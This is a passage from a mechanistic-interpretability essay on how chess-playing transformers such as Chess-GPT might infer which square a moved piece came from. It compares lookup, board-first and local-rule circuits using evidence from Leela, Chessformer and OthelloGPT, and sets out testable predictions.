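The clearest evidence that attention can learn how chess pieces move comes from networks that receive the board position itself. These networks have 64 tokens, one for each square, and their attention heads move information between squares.

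In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied the network that proposes moves for the engine Leela Chess Zero. It has 15 layers with 24 attention heads each. By looking at attention patterns in random positions, they found 22 heads that focus on squares a knight's move away, 27 for bishop moves and 29 for rook moves. They found at most a handful for queen moves, and suspect the network combines rook and bishop heads instead.

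These heads affect which move Leela chooses. Jenner and colleagues tested this on puzzles whose solutions ran to more than three half-moves. They stopped the heads for the type of piece making the third half-move from carrying information out of the square where that piece would land. In 60% of the puzzles, this lowered the log odds of the best move by at least 1.5, enough to reduce a probability from 50% to 18%. Blocking the heads for other types of piece had little effect.

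They also trained a 32-dimensional probe with the same mathematical form as an attention score. Part of the probe takes the square where a future move will land and predicts the square it will start from. The whole probe predicted the player's move after next with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on an untrained network. A product of the vectors for two squares can therefore help match a move's starting square to its destination, at least when the vectors also contain information about the position.

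Leela didn't have to learn most of the geometry, though. For each square, its input includes 64 numbers that mark which other squares some piece could reach from there in one move. The heads only had to separate knight moves from the rest.

Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, trained a related network that had to learn the board's geometry through adjustable vectors for every pair of squares. Most heads in their largest model learned to follow the movement of one type of piece, even when no such piece was left on the board. One head in the eleventh of its 15 layers attends to the pieces that can move to a given square, which is how a parser would look for candidates. Similar heads appeared in models of different sizes, always in the second half of the layers. Monroe and Chalmers suggest that these heads depend on information about piece movement from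 earlier layers.

The adjustable pair vectors helped a small model but weren't essential. With ordinary position embeddings, which contain no chess geometry, the model matched the target move 57.4% of the time, compared with 59.3% with the pair vectors.

In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) use attention scores that change with the board position. Each score is the sum of the usual product of two token vectors and a bias for that pair of squares, which the network calculates from a summary of the whole board. In one example with a white rook on c1, the bias favours squares a rook's move away and the product favours important pieces, so together they direct attention to a pinned black knight on c5.

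Monroe and colleagues measured attention in 30,000 positions from Lichess games to see what each of the two parts contributes. The table shows the similarity of each part's scores as average correlations.

| Comparison | Bias | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Same starting square, different positions | 0.770 | 0.230 |
| Different starting squares, same position | 0.005 | 0.816 |

The bias depends mostly on the square, as expected if it encodes geometry, and the product depends mostly on the position. The bias isn't completely fixed, since in one head it covers many kinds of piece movement early in the game and mainly king moves later.

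A head linked to one type of piece may also do something other than work out where that piece can go. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) describes Litman's work on a small version of Chessformer, in which one head helps suppress aimless knight moves.

### Why a list of moves is different

These results show that attention can represent knight moves and rook lines, but not that Chess-GPT uses attention to find origins, because its tokens are characters in a game record. In a network with one token per square, such as Leela, the g1 token always represents g1 and starts with information about what is there now. In a PGN string, g1 may appear several times or never, and each mention records a past move. A Leela head that attends from f3 to the squares a knight's move away therefore gets information about what is on them now, not records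 of pieces that have since left.

Chessformer is especially weak evidence for the lookup because a separate bias supplies most of the geometry, leaving little for the product of token vectors to supply. Chess-GPT has no such bias and would have to fit the geometry, the piece type and the age of the move into one product. Monroe and colleagues also argue that models with moves as tokens rebuild the board at each token instead of dividing the work between tokens, as their own model does.

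Davis and Sukthankar, in *Decoding Chess Mastery*, studied attention in a model that reads moves. They used the UCI model from Toshniwal and colleagues, which has 12 layers of 12 heads and reads each move as two tokens, the origin and the destination. They averaged each head's attention over the first 20 tokens of 1,000 Lichess games. Four patterns, named after their appearance, were the most common:

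| Pattern | What the head attends to | Heads |
|---|---|---|
| Big Checkers | all earlier moves by one player | 20 |
| Columns | only earlier origins, or only earlier destinations | 7 |
| Window Pane | in the main example, White's earlier destinations when choosing White's next destination, and everything about equally at other times | 7 |
| Checkers | earlier origins when choosing an origin, earlier destinations when choosing a destination | 3 |

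Of these 37 heads, 32 are in the first seven layers. The lookup requires a head that can pick out one side's earlier destinations, and this model has such heads. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found similar heads, which attend to one player's moves, in a model of Othello, a simpler board game. Those in early layers attend to that player's moves across the whole game, while those in later layers attend only to the most recent ones.

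Neither result shows a head choosing between two knights. Averaging over 1,000 games would hide any such head, because the right earlier move comes at a different place in each game. Davis and Sukthankar's games also stop after five moves by each side, too early for many pieces to have left a square they had moved to. The text given to their model includes each move's origin square, so the model doesn't have to look it up in earlier moves.

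In *Watching a Language Model Learning Chess*, Stöckl (2021) studied models trained on SAN. In two example positions, the whole sequence of earlier moves influenced the next move, and in one the latest moves clearly had the most influence. In the other, a complicated middlegame, the model tried to recapture on the d-file with a rook or queen when no such move was legal. A model that relied on where pieces had landed earlier could make this mistake, but so could one that lost track of the position in some other way.

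### Predictions

If Chess-GPT uses last-arrival lookup when it reads a move, some head should attend from the end of each knight move to the end of the move that brought that knight to the square it is leaving. For "7.Nd2" in the worked example, the head should attend from the "2" back to the "3" of "Nb3". If the knight hasn't moved before, the attention should go to the semicolon or some other fixed place. Researchers would have to check this game by game, since averaging across games would hide the pattern. If the model does the lookup after reading the move instead, the attention should come from later tokens, such as the next full stop.

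If the model uses this circuit, the probe for c3 should still wrongly show a white knight after 7.Nb5, because the attention went to the stale arrival on d4. The order of the moves should also matter. The same position arises from 1.e4 c5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.d4 cxd4 4.Nxd4 Nf6 5.Nc3 e5 6.Nb3 Be7, where one knight reaches c3 after the other reaches d4. With the same scores as before, c3 gets 72% of the weight instead of 5%, so the lookup finds the right origin for 7.Nb5. A model that worked from a correct board would find the origin equally well in both games.

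Finally, accuracy should fall as a side makes more moves with its knights or rooks. If a side has made eight knight moves and both knights have moved, six of the arrivals are stale. About half of those are on the right colour, and a random square of that colour is a knight's move from the destination about 16% of the time, which gives an average of 0.5 misleading squares. Six stale rook arrivals would give about 1.3, since 14 of the other 63 squares are in line with any destination. These figures are rough because real pieces don't land on random squares, but accuracy should fall more for rooks than for knights, and not at all for kings and lone queens.

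Positions get harder to track later in a game for other reasons, so a fair test would compare moves at the same point in different games. If accuracy still fell with the number of earlier rook moves, that would support the simple lookup. If accuracy stayed level, the model might be using recorded departures to discount arrivals at squares the rook has since left, or it might not be using the lookup at all.

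## Could the model form an approximate board first and test each candidate on it?

Last-arrival lookup makes mistakes with blocked rooks and pinned knights because an attention score compares only two squares. A model could avoid these mistakes through board-first resolution, in which it keeps a board, as a chess program does, and checks which candidate could have made the move on it. The model's board would be unfinished when it checks, since each layer can read earlier tokens only as the previous layer left them. But a board with a few mistakes is often good enough to find an origin, and each origin found removes a mistake.

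Even one layer can produce a fairly good board if the text includes the origin squares. The one-layer transformer that Walker and Lyons trained on UCI moves seldom got a whole position right, but it averaged only about three mistakes among the 75 facts per position (95.8% correct). The two-layer model averaged 0.4 mistakes. A first attempt from SAN would be worse because it would still include pieces on squares they had left.

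### The circuit step by step

1. The first layer gathers the characters of each move and records the arrival, as in last-arrival lookup.
2. Heads in the second layer collect the arrivals from all earlier moves. Each square holds whatever landed there last, or its starting piece if nothing has. This rough board has too many pieces.
3. At the last character of each move, MLP neurons test the candidates on the rough board. If only one could have moved, they record that its square is now empty.
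4. Heads in the third layer read these records from earlier moves and remove the leftover pieces.
5. The third layer's MLP tests any unresolved candidates on the improved board, and later layers repeat the process.

With an approximate board, the heads collect information from many moves at once and the MLP selects between the candidates, whereas the lookup requires a head to pick out one earlier move.

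The circuit works only if the model stores facts that don't help it predict the next character. After "Ne2" the next character is almost always a space, whether or not g1 is empty. Training can still teach the model to record that g1 is empty, because this information helps it predict later characters. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn study this effect, known as pre-caching, in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026). When they blocked pre-caching during training, small transformers could not learn a task in which one attention layer has to use the output of another.

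Rofin and colleagues also studied a transformer trained on Othello games. They estimated why it had learned about squares that didn't affect the next legal moves. Pre-caching contributed, with a 95% interval of 0.55 to 3.05 on their scale. The use of the same parameters at every token contributed more, with an interval of 2.93 to 9.91, because a computation that is useful at one point in the game also runs at others.

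### Three layers on a short game

The game with the pinned knight shows how the repairs could work:

1.d4 Nf6 2.c4 e6 3.Nc3 Bb4 4.e3 O-O 5.Ne2

The table follows White's pieces at the "2" of the last move, after layer 1 has gathered the characters.

| Layer | White's knights | Leftover White pawns | What the MLP works out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | b1, c3, e2, g1 | c2, d2 | nothing yet, because c3 and g1 both seem possible |
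| 3 | c3, e2, g1 | none | the c3 knight is pinned |
| 4 | c3, e2, g1 | none | the knight came from g1, leaving c3 and e2 |

The approximate board in layer 2 has 20 white pieces instead of 16. On that board, the leftover pawn on d2 seems to shield the king from Black's bishop, so the c3 knight doesn't look pinned. The origins of 1.d4, 2.c4 and 3.Nc3 don't depend on any other origin, so layer 2 already records at those moves that d2, c2 and b1 are empty.

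In layer 3, the heads bring these corrections to the "2" of "Ne2". With d2 empty, the MLP can detect the pin. All the neurons in a layer compute at the same time, so only neurons in layer 4 or later can use this result. A neuron in layer 4 can combine "knight to e2", "knight on g1" and "c3 knight pinned" into "g1 is now empty".

A correction has to identify the piece that left. White moves a pawn from e2 with 4.e3, then moves the knight to e2 on the next move. If the model recorded only "e2 is empty" at 4.e3, a later token that gave this record too much weight could erase the knight. Recording "remove a white pawn from e2" avoids this problem.

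In the earlier continuation of this game (5...d5 6.Ng3 h5 7.Bd3 h4 8.Ne2), the model can't find the origin of 8.Ne2 until layer 5, because that origin depends on the origin of 5.Ne2.

### A neuron for one knight move

The neuron in layer 4 needs three inputs. Let *a* be 1 if a white knight has just arrived on e2, *k* be 1 if the board has a white knight on g1, and *p* be 1 if the c3 knight is pinned. Each is 0 otherwise. The neuron could compute

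$$h=\max(0,\;a+k+p-2)$$

This gives 1 when all three facts hold and 0 when any is missing. The model then multiplies *h* by a vector that means "remove the knight from g1" and adds the result to the residual stream. Real networks often use a smoother function that works in much the same way.

Both facts about the board have to be available in the residual stream. Karvonen lists pinned pieces among the rules Chess-GPT learned, but the model's high share of legal moves doesn't show how it represents a pin.

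The neuron above works only if there is a pinned knight on c3. After 1.e4 e5 2.Ne2, White has no knight there, yet the knight still came from g1. A more general neuron subtracts 1 for every rival knight that could legally have gone to e2:

$$h=\max\Big(0,\;a+k-\sum_s r_s-1\Big)$$

Here *s* runs over the other squares a knight's move from e2 (c1, c3, d4, f4 and g3), and $r_s$ is 1 if a white knight stands on *s* and is free to leave. Before the model accounts for the pin, the sum is 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 = 0, and afterwards it is 1 + 1 − 0 − 1 = 1. The "g" in "Nge2" could add 1 to offset the 1 subtracted for another knight that can reach e2.

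The inputs can be between 0 and 1. If the evidence that the c3 knight is pinned is inconclusive, $r_{c3}$ could be 0.5 and the neuron would partly remove the g1 knight. Later layers could then complete or reverse this removal.

### How many neurons a rook would need

A rook neuron has to check the squares in between. For a rook moving from *s* to *d*, let $o_q$ be 1 if square *q* is occupied, let *a* be 1 if a rook has just arrived on *d*, and let *k* be 1 if there was a rook on *s*. The neuron could compute

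$$h=\max\Big(0,\;a+k-\sum_{q\,\in\,\mathrm{between}(s,d)}o_q-1\Big)$$

For 6.Rd1 in the earlier rook game, the f1 rook scores 1 + 1 − 0 − 1 = 1. The knight on b1 and the bishop on c1 bring the a1 rook's sum down to −1, which counts as 0.

This neuron checks only one rook. That check is enough on a correct board if no pins are involved, because the notation would include an extra letter if both rooks could have made the move.

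With one neuron for each pair of origin and destination squares, knights need 336 neurons and rooks need 64 × 14 = 896, or 2.7 times as many. Each rook neuron must also check the squares in between, of which there are two on average and at most six. If the model labels pieces "mine" and "yours" instead of White and Black, the same neurons work for both players.

The numbers are much larger if each neuron can recognise only one specific situation. A knight neuron would then respond to a specific combination of destination, knight that moved and pinned rival, and there are 1,672 such combinations. A rook neuron would respond to a specific combination of destination, rook that moved, other rook and one blocker in its way. With the two rooks approaching from different directions, there are 14,784 combinations, almost nine times as many as for knights.

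| Design | Knight | Rook |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron per origin and destination | 336 | 896 |
| One neuron per combination with a rival | 1,672 | 14,784 |

If Chess-GPT has the usual four neurons for each of the 512 numbers in its vectors, each layer has 2,048 neurons. The first design would use 1,232 of them in every layer that tests candidates, so several layers could each have a copy. The second would need 16,456 neurons for one copy, slightly more than the 16,384 in all 8 layers. A model using board-first resolution would therefore have to share neurons between situations, as the sums above do.

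### Evidence from Othello

In *Understanding How Chess-Playing Language Models Compute Linear Board Representations*, a 2025 workshop paper, Mei proposed an algorithm for how a GPT-2-style transformer trained on chess games in PGN computes the board state. The abstract doesn't give the algorithm's steps, so it doesn't show whether the model forms an approximate board before working out which piece moved.

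Researchers have described a circuit of this general kind in more detail for Othello. Players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. The text of a move gives only the new disc's square, so a reader needs the board before the move to know which discs flipped, just as a reader of SAN often needs it to know which square a piece came from.

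OthelloGPT learned to predict moves in 20 million games of random legal play. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) gives its size as 8 layers, 8 heads per layer, vectors of 512 numbers and 25.3 million parameters, which closely matches the smaller Chess-GPT. The paper's linear probes correctly classified 99.40%, 99.48% and 99.43% of squares after the model's last three layers. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) had already reported that such probes were accurate by the middle layers. OthelloGPT therefore has an accurate board before its last layers, even though a game can have 60 moves.

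Jim Maar (2025) investigated how the model arrives at its board. In each layer, the board was very accurate up to some point in the game and then became less accurate. This fits gradual correction, in which later positions depend on more earlier moves and take more layers to get right.

Most of the attention heads attend to only one player's moves, and they usually give less weight to older moves. Their attention hardly changes from game to game, with an average variance of 0.0007 over 200 games, so they can't be searching for a particular earlier move. Maar proposed instead that each head copies each disc's colour from many earlier moves at once, with a stronger signal from moves where the disc flipped.

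For one disc, the result would be roughly

$$\hat c_i=\sum_j A_{ij}\,g_j\,c_j$$

where $A_{ij}$ is the attention to move *j*, $c_j$ is the disc's colour as recorded there (+1 for black, −1 for white), and $g_j$ is larger if the disc flipped on that move. Suppose the disc turned black on move 16, but the model wrongly recorded it as white on moves 17 and 18. With attention of 0.2, 0.25 and 0.3, and a signal four times as strong for the flip, the total is 0.8 − 0.25 − 0.3 = 0.25. The disc correctly comes out black. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

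Maar found a case like this in the model's second layer. At move 18, the model had recorded the D3 disc as white, although the disc had flipped to black at move 16. At move 19, attention corrected the record to black, and the MLP then changed it back to white because the new move had trapped the disc. The label for D3 went from "yours" to "mine" and back within one layer, so a probe used only between layers would have missed the correction.

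*Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (He, Ge and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar step at move 8 of another game. Attention heads combined the board computed at earlier moves with the current move's changes to get the discs around d3 right. This finding comes from particular inputs, and the researchers don't claim that it explains the whole model.

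To test the copying idea more widely, Maar kept only each disc's colour and whether it had just flipped, along with an average vector, and passed this through the attention layers. Over 64,000 games, the resulting colours agreed with those from the full attention output 81.8% of the time, and up to 97% for some combinations of layer, move and square. With only the information about flips, agreement was 76.8%. Maar regards the circuit as a rough approximation because the heads clearly do something more complicated as well.

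In the last layer, attention supplies almost everything the MLP needs. When Maar replaced the rest of that MLP's input with the output of the first layer, the model's top choice was illegal 0.061% of the time, up from 0.007% normally. The attention could still read the current token as well as earlier ones, so this doesn't show how much of the information came from earlier moves.

### Whether single neurons do the updating

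Some neurons in OthelloGPT seem to combine facts the way the knight neuron would. *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours* traces a small circuit that shifts the model's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs" when a player has just placed a disc on A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied.

Maar tested whether neurons like this could account for flipping in general, using rules that each specified a disc at the far end of a line, a direction, and the number of discs to flip in between. Maar counted a neuron as following a rule if its activation averaged at least 0.17 higher when the rule applied. For each move, Maar left the neurons for the relevant rules working and replaced every other neuron's activation with its average.

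This reproduced the model's flips no better than averaging all the neurons, except in later layers, where many neurons were still working. The neuron that flipped D3 did behave as expected in its own example. Maar tested only one family of rules and noted that the code might have had a bug, but the result is still evidence against a simple circuit in which a few neurons carry out each update.

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar contrast between layers. Neurons in the sixth layer mostly help identify legal moves, and short decision trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons there. The earlier layers build the board and seem to spread that work over many neurons. If Chess-GPT is similar, the calculation that empties g1 may also be spread over many neurons.

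### Where Othello differs

Othello discs never move, so a reader can tell which squares are occupied from the moves alone and can be uncertain only about the discs' colours. In chess, a reader can also be wrong about whether a square is occupied, and a piece mistakenly left on the approximate board can block a rook or hide a pin.

Othello and chess moves also change the board differently. An Othello move can flip discs in several directions, and the reader can check each direction separately. An ordinary chess move empties one square, so a reader who is unsure which of two knights moved has to choose between them. Maar's circuit shows how attention could carry a board forward and correct it, but it doesn't involve a choice like this.

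Averaging over recent moves is also riskier in chess. If the model wrongly leaves a knight on g1 after 5.Ne2, later tokens may copy the mistake. Many moves can pass before one contradicts it, such as White castling kingside or a knight move that would have needed an extra letter if a knight were still on g1.

Both kinds of model represent pieces relative to the player. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* notes that linear probes on chess models work for "mine" and "yours" but not for White and Black. The "mine" and "yours" labels swap after every half-move, so a head copying a board from the opponent's last move would have to reverse them. This is easier for heads that attend to only one player's moves, because each head can either always swap the labels or never swap them.

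### Predictions

If a model uses board-first resolution, probes should be able to read the position before a move at an earlier stage than the move's origin. At the "2" of 5.Ne2, they should show knights on c3 and g1 and an empty d2 before they show that g1 has emptied. Researchers would need to check between attention and the MLP as well as between layers, since Maar's example changed twice within one layer. They would also need to leave out pieces on their starting squares, which a probe can often guess from how far the game has gone. A model using last-arrival lookup could instead find the origin while probes still couldn't read most of the board.

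Mistakes about blockers should also lead to mistakes about origins. Let $\hat B$ be the board that probes read from the model just before it works out the origin. When $\hat B$ is wrong, the model should tend to choose the square in $O(\hat B,m)$, which the parser's procedure finds from $\hat B$, instead of the true origin.

In the earlier rook game, for example, a bishop left over on c1 might lead the model to keep the a1 rook on its square at 9.Rad1, which would give White rooks on a1, d1 and f1. If the model had wrongly cleared both b1 and c1 before 6.Rd1, neurons that ignore rivals would remove both rooks, while neurons that subtract for rivals would remove neither. The simple lookup would make the same choice whatever the model had on those squares.

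Some origins should become readable later than others. In the example, 3.Nc3 and 6.Ng3 need only the rough board, so layer 2 can find their origins. The origin of 5.Ne2 becomes readable at layer 4, and that of 8.Ne2 at layer 5. The exact layers could differ in a trained model, but the order should be the same unless the model has a shortcut for one of these moves. Last-arrival lookup would instead produce an origin for all four moves at the same layer, even when that origin was wrong.

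Shallow models should also make the most errors on moves that depend on long chains of earlier origins. The 16-layer Chess-GPT should therefore have its largest advantage over the 8-layer model on these moves, and little advantage on knight moves that can be resolved from the rough board alone.

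## Could many local rules and the habits of human play be enough?

Last-arrival lookup and board-first resolution both include a step that works out where a piece came from. A model might do without this step and instead learn thousands of local rules, each of which pushes the model's estimate for some square towards "empty" when certain moves appear in the text. Any one rule could often be wrong, as long as their sum was usually right.

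Local rules suit a transformer. Training rewards good predictions, whatever method produces them. A rule like "Nf3 early in the game empties g1" depends on only a few characters of text, so the model can apply it in its first layer, before it has worked out the board position. And people's games are repetitive enough for a limited set of rules to cover most moves.

### How the rules add up

Let $p_s$ be the probability the model gives to square *s* having just emptied. The rules could combine as

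$$\ln\frac{p_s}{1-p_s}=b_s+\sum_r w_{rs}\,a_r$$

where $a_r$ is 1 if rule *r* applies and 0 otherwise, $w_{rs}$ is how strongly that rule pushes the square towards "empty", and $b_s$ is a starting value. The residual stream already adds up the neurons' contributions in this way.

A well-known opening line shows how it might work. It begins 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.Bb5 a6. White's bishop then retreats to a4, and the game continues:

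4...Nf6 5.O-O Be7 6.Re1 b5 7.Bb3 O-O 8.c3 d5 9.exd5 Nxd5 10.Nxe5 Nxe5 11.Rxe5 c6 12.d4 Bd6 13.Re1

White plays "Re1" twice, first from f1 and then from e5. On move 13, the rule "Re1 soon after O-O empties f1" is no help, since f1 has been empty for seven moves. But two other rules could point to e5. A rook captured there two moves ago, which might make e5 the origin with odds of 4 to 1. Black's bishop has also just attacked e5, and players usually move an attacked rook, which might give odds of 5 to 1. If the two rules are independent and the starting odds are even, the combined odds are 20 to 1, or 95%. (These odds are only an illustration.)

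The second rule reflects a habit, because the laws of chess don't require White to move the rook. The rule would be useless in a game of random moves.

### Six rules and when they fail

The table lists six rules that a model could plausibly learn from human games. For each rule, the last column gives an extra condition that would make that rule always true.

| Rule | When the piece came from somewhere else | Condition that makes the rule exact |
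|---|---|---|
| White's Nf3 early in the game empties g1 | the other knight went to d2 and now continues to f3 | White has not moved a knight before |
| Black's Nc6 early in the game empties b8 | the knight is returning from a5 | Black has not moved a knight before |
| White's Be2 empties f1 | the bishop had already gone to b5 | White has not moved a bishop to a light square before |
| White's e4 empties e2 | the pawn stopped on e3 first | no white pawn has ever landed on e3 |
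| White's Re1 soon after O-O empties f1 | the rook is returning along the e-file | White has not moved a rook since castling, and Black has not captured on f1 |
| White's Rc1 empties a1 | a knight on b1 blocks that rook, and the f1 rook moves | none without knowing which squares are occupied |

When one of the first five rules fails, the square it names is usually empty anyway, because the piece that started there left earlier. The mistake is a leftover piece on the true origin. This happens in another common opening:

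1.e4 e6 2.d4 d5 3.Nd2 Nf6 4.e5 Nfd7 5.Bd3 c5 6.c3 Nc6 7.Ne2 cxd4 8.cxd4 f6 9.exf6 Nxf6 10.Nf3

The knight on f3 came from d2, and g1 has been empty since move 7. A model with only the first rule would leave a knight on d2. If White castles first (10.O-O Bd6 11.Nf3), the king is on g1, so the rule must clear g1 only if a knight is there.

The condition for Re1 works because a rook on f1 can always go to e1 if another rook can. Any pin on the f1 rook must run along the first rank, which includes e1, so a pin can't stop it from moving there. If the other rook had moved to e1, the notation would need an extra letter to show which rook moved. "Early in the game" and "soon after O-O" are rough substitutes for these conditions.

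Rules for castling and for the origins of pawn captures need no condition.

Most of the conditions depend only on whether a certain kind of move has appeared, which attention can easily detect. OthelloGPT has to do much the same to compute which squares are blank, since a square stays filled once a player has moved there. *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank* traces this to attention heads in the first layer, which pass on information about the squares that earlier moves filled.

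The exact rules mostly cover a piece's first move. For later moves, the model would need rules about pairs of moves, such as "Nf3 soon after Nd2 empties d2". A full set of these would give much the same answers as last-arrival lookup, but the model would have to learn each pair separately and might never learn the rare ones. Rook moves such as Rc1 are harder because an exact rule depends on whether the squares in between are empty, so a model that doesn't track the board would have to rely on the habits of human play.

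### Why human games encourage local rules

Games seldom follow the same moves for long, but a local rule can apply when only a small part of the game repeats. Knights usually develop to the same few squares, and a rook often goes to e1 after castling, whatever is happening elsewhere on the board.

Some situations appear in the training data far more often than others. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, report that the Lichess games Karvonen collected contain about 1.1 billion half-moves, excluding very long games. A situation that arises once in a million half-moves therefore occurs about 1,100 times, which gives training plenty of chances to correct a mistake. There are very few chances when a situation arises once in a hundred million half-moves, because it occurs only about 11 times.

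Examples that are too hard for the model may also encourage shortcuts. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) studied transformers trained to tell whether points in a network were connected. The models could learn both an exact method and a heuristic. When the researchers removed networks that were too large for the model's depth from the training data, a simplified one-layer model relied on the exact method. A standard transformer trained with this restriction also succeeded on long chains, while one trained without it failed. If chess is similar, games with long chains of origins could lead a shallow model to rely on habits of human play, even for moves whose origins it has enough layers to work out.

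### The evidence from Othello

The idea that a transformer could build a board from many local rules comes largely from a 2024 project on OthelloGPT. The researchers' best guess was that the model used a "bag of heuristics", although they couldn't rule out that it also used a compact algorithm.

Its main example was the A4 circuit from *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, in which a second-layer neuron pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". A first-layer neuron blocks the second-layer neuron if B4 is still blank, using information from three attention heads about whether B4 appeared earlier in the game.

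The rule checks whether B4 and C4 are filled but not whose discs are there, so it sometimes gives the wrong answer. In 6 of the 50 games examined, one of the two squares was blank, and the neuron correctly stayed inactive. In another 7, at least one of the squares should have been "mine", but the neuron still pushed it towards "theirs". Later parts of the model corrected all seven mistakes, by the end of the second layer in one game, the fourth in four games and the fifth in two.

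Local rules should behave this way, with some giving wrong results and others outweighing them. But the rule explained only 20–25% of one change in the model's representation of C4, and the case study did not establish whether many similar rules produce its representation of the rest of the board.

The project also found 610 neurons that recognised groups of board patterns with an F1 score above 0.99 in a test on 60,000 positions. F1 combines how often a neuron is right when it activates with what share of the relevant positions it detects, and a perfect score is 1. Each pattern is a line of discs that makes a particular move legal. There are 1,036 such patterns, and neurons in the fifth to seventh layers recognised 75.2% of them to this standard.

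The 610 neurons are weaker evidence about origins than the A4 rule because they use the board to find legal moves, whereas finding an origin is part of working out the board. OthelloGPT also learned from random games, so its rules reflect the geometry of Othello rather than the habits of players.

### Finding rules with decision trees

Singh and colleagues automated the search for rule-based neurons. For each neuron, they trained a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions, to predict how active the neuron would be. The questions could use 320 facts: whether each of the 64 squares was "mine", "yours" or empty, where the last move was played, and which discs had just flipped. They trained the trees on 6,000 games and allowed at most four questions per prediction.

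Each path through a tree to a high activation gives a rule, such as "this square is blank and that one is theirs". The neuron's full description joins these rules with "or". The trees predicted activations better than a linear regression limited to a few facts. They also predicted whether a neuron was on or off better than RIPPER, an older rule-learning method.

Singh and colleagues tested whether the neurons affect the model's moves as the trees suggest. For each of the 60 playable squares, they chose two patterns that could make a move there legal, one running diagonally and the other along a row or column. They switched off the neurons whose trees matched one pattern (the target) and used the other pattern as a control. If the trees are right, this should reduce the move's probability more when the target pattern makes it legal than when the control pattern does. The table gives the results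 from 500 test games, with separate figures for the 48 squares outside the central 4-by-4 area.

| Effect on the legal move | Target, all squares | Control, all squares | Target, outer 48 | Control, outer 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average drop in probability | 0.057 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Fell below 10% of its original probability | 28.7% | 9.4% | 34.4% | 7.9% |
| Fell below 1% of its original probability | 5.8% | 1.5% | 7.7% | 0.76% |

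The neurons clearly matter more for the patterns their trees describe. But in most cases the move kept more than a tenth of its probability, so other parts of the model must support it too. In a separate test, the model still predicted legal moves well when the trees' outputs replaced the rule-based neurons across whole layers, but it did much worse when the neurons' average activations replaced them.

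The decision trees explained much less in the early layers. In *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, Maar tried to reproduce disc flips from rule-based neurons, but this mostly failed. The evidence for local rules is therefore weakest for working out the board state, which corresponds to finding the square a piece moved from in chess. However, a tree for a single neuron would miss a rule that several neurons carry out together.

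### Many rules or one algorithm?

A circuit that does many things in parallel can look like a collection of unrelated rules even when it carries out one compact algorithm. Addition is a good example. On paper, people carry digits from right to left, one column at a time. A circuit can instead work out every carry at once. For two binary numbers with digits $a_i$ and $b_i$, counted from the right, the carry into column *i* is

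$$c_i=\bigvee_{j<i}\Big(a_j\wedge b_j\wedge\bigwedge_{j<k<i}(a_k\vee b_k)\Big)$$

where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". In words, some column to the right has two 1s, and every column in between has at least one. Each part of the circuit checks a few digits, so someone who looked at the parts separately might see only local rules. But one formula generates all of them, and the answer is always right.

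Under board-first resolution, the knight neuron for g1 and f3 would also look like a local rule, "Nf3 with a knight on g1 empties g1", even though all 336 knight neurons follow the same formula. Finding neurons like this in Chess-GPT therefore wouldn't show whether it uses many local rules or board-first resolution.

A better test would be to generate the whole set of neurons from a short formula and put them into the model in place of its own. If the model still tracked the board, the formula would be a good compact description. Singh and colleagues fitted each tree to its neuron separately, so their trees don't test this. Researchers could also check whether a rule for one square carries over to shifted squares. The 2024 project reported that the A4 rule doesn't, which is some evidence against a single formula.

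Transformers can apply one rule in many places. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) proves that a single transformer block can update every cell in a ring from its own value and those of its two neighbours. Two attention heads fetch the neighbours' values, and the feed-forward part combines them with the cell's own. This works because each cell is a token and the model uses the same parameters for every token.

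In Chess-GPT, the tokens are characters in a game record, so a neuron for g1 and f3 can work on every move of the game, but it doesn't automatically work for b1 and c3. The model needs separate weights for those squares even if the rule is the same, and its design doesn't ensure that both sets of weights are equally accurate. If training leaves out the rarest pairs of squares, an incomplete general algorithm may differ little in practice from a large set of local rules.

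### Predictions

If Chess-GPT relies mainly on local rules, it should make more errors as a move's origin becomes rarer for its destination in the training games. Researchers could test this by comparing knight moves to f3 from g1, d2 and other squares, matched for move number and number of candidates. Last-arrival lookup would give the right origin for 10.Nf3 in the earlier example, because the text records a knight's arrival on d2 and the knight on e2 can't reach f3. But that opening is common enough that the model could have learned a special rule for it, so the test should use the same manoeuvre in openings that people seldom play.

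Accuracy should also fall sharply on random legal games. Balogh and Jelasity tested a 12-layer model, trained on Karvonen's Lichess games rewritten in UCI, against an opponent that played random legal moves. The model broke a rule or wrongly predicted the end of the game in 10.7% of games that began with moves from the training data, and in 24.4%, 36.0% and 49.5% of games that began with 20, 40 and 60 random half-moves. For a version that had also learned to report the board, the rate rose from 7.5% to 34.3%. The model clearly relied on familiar games, but UCI gives each move's origin square, so difficulty finding it can't explain the drop.

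Other results suggest that doing worse on random games wouldn't be enough to show that a model uses local rules. The transformers tested by Walker and Lyons did worse on random games than on human ones, even when the text included each move's origin square. But in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) found that a 270-million-parameter model consistently chose valid moves in situations very different from its training data. Choosing a valid move is a different task from finding every origin in a game record, but the result shows that chess transformers can learn rules that hold outside familiar play.

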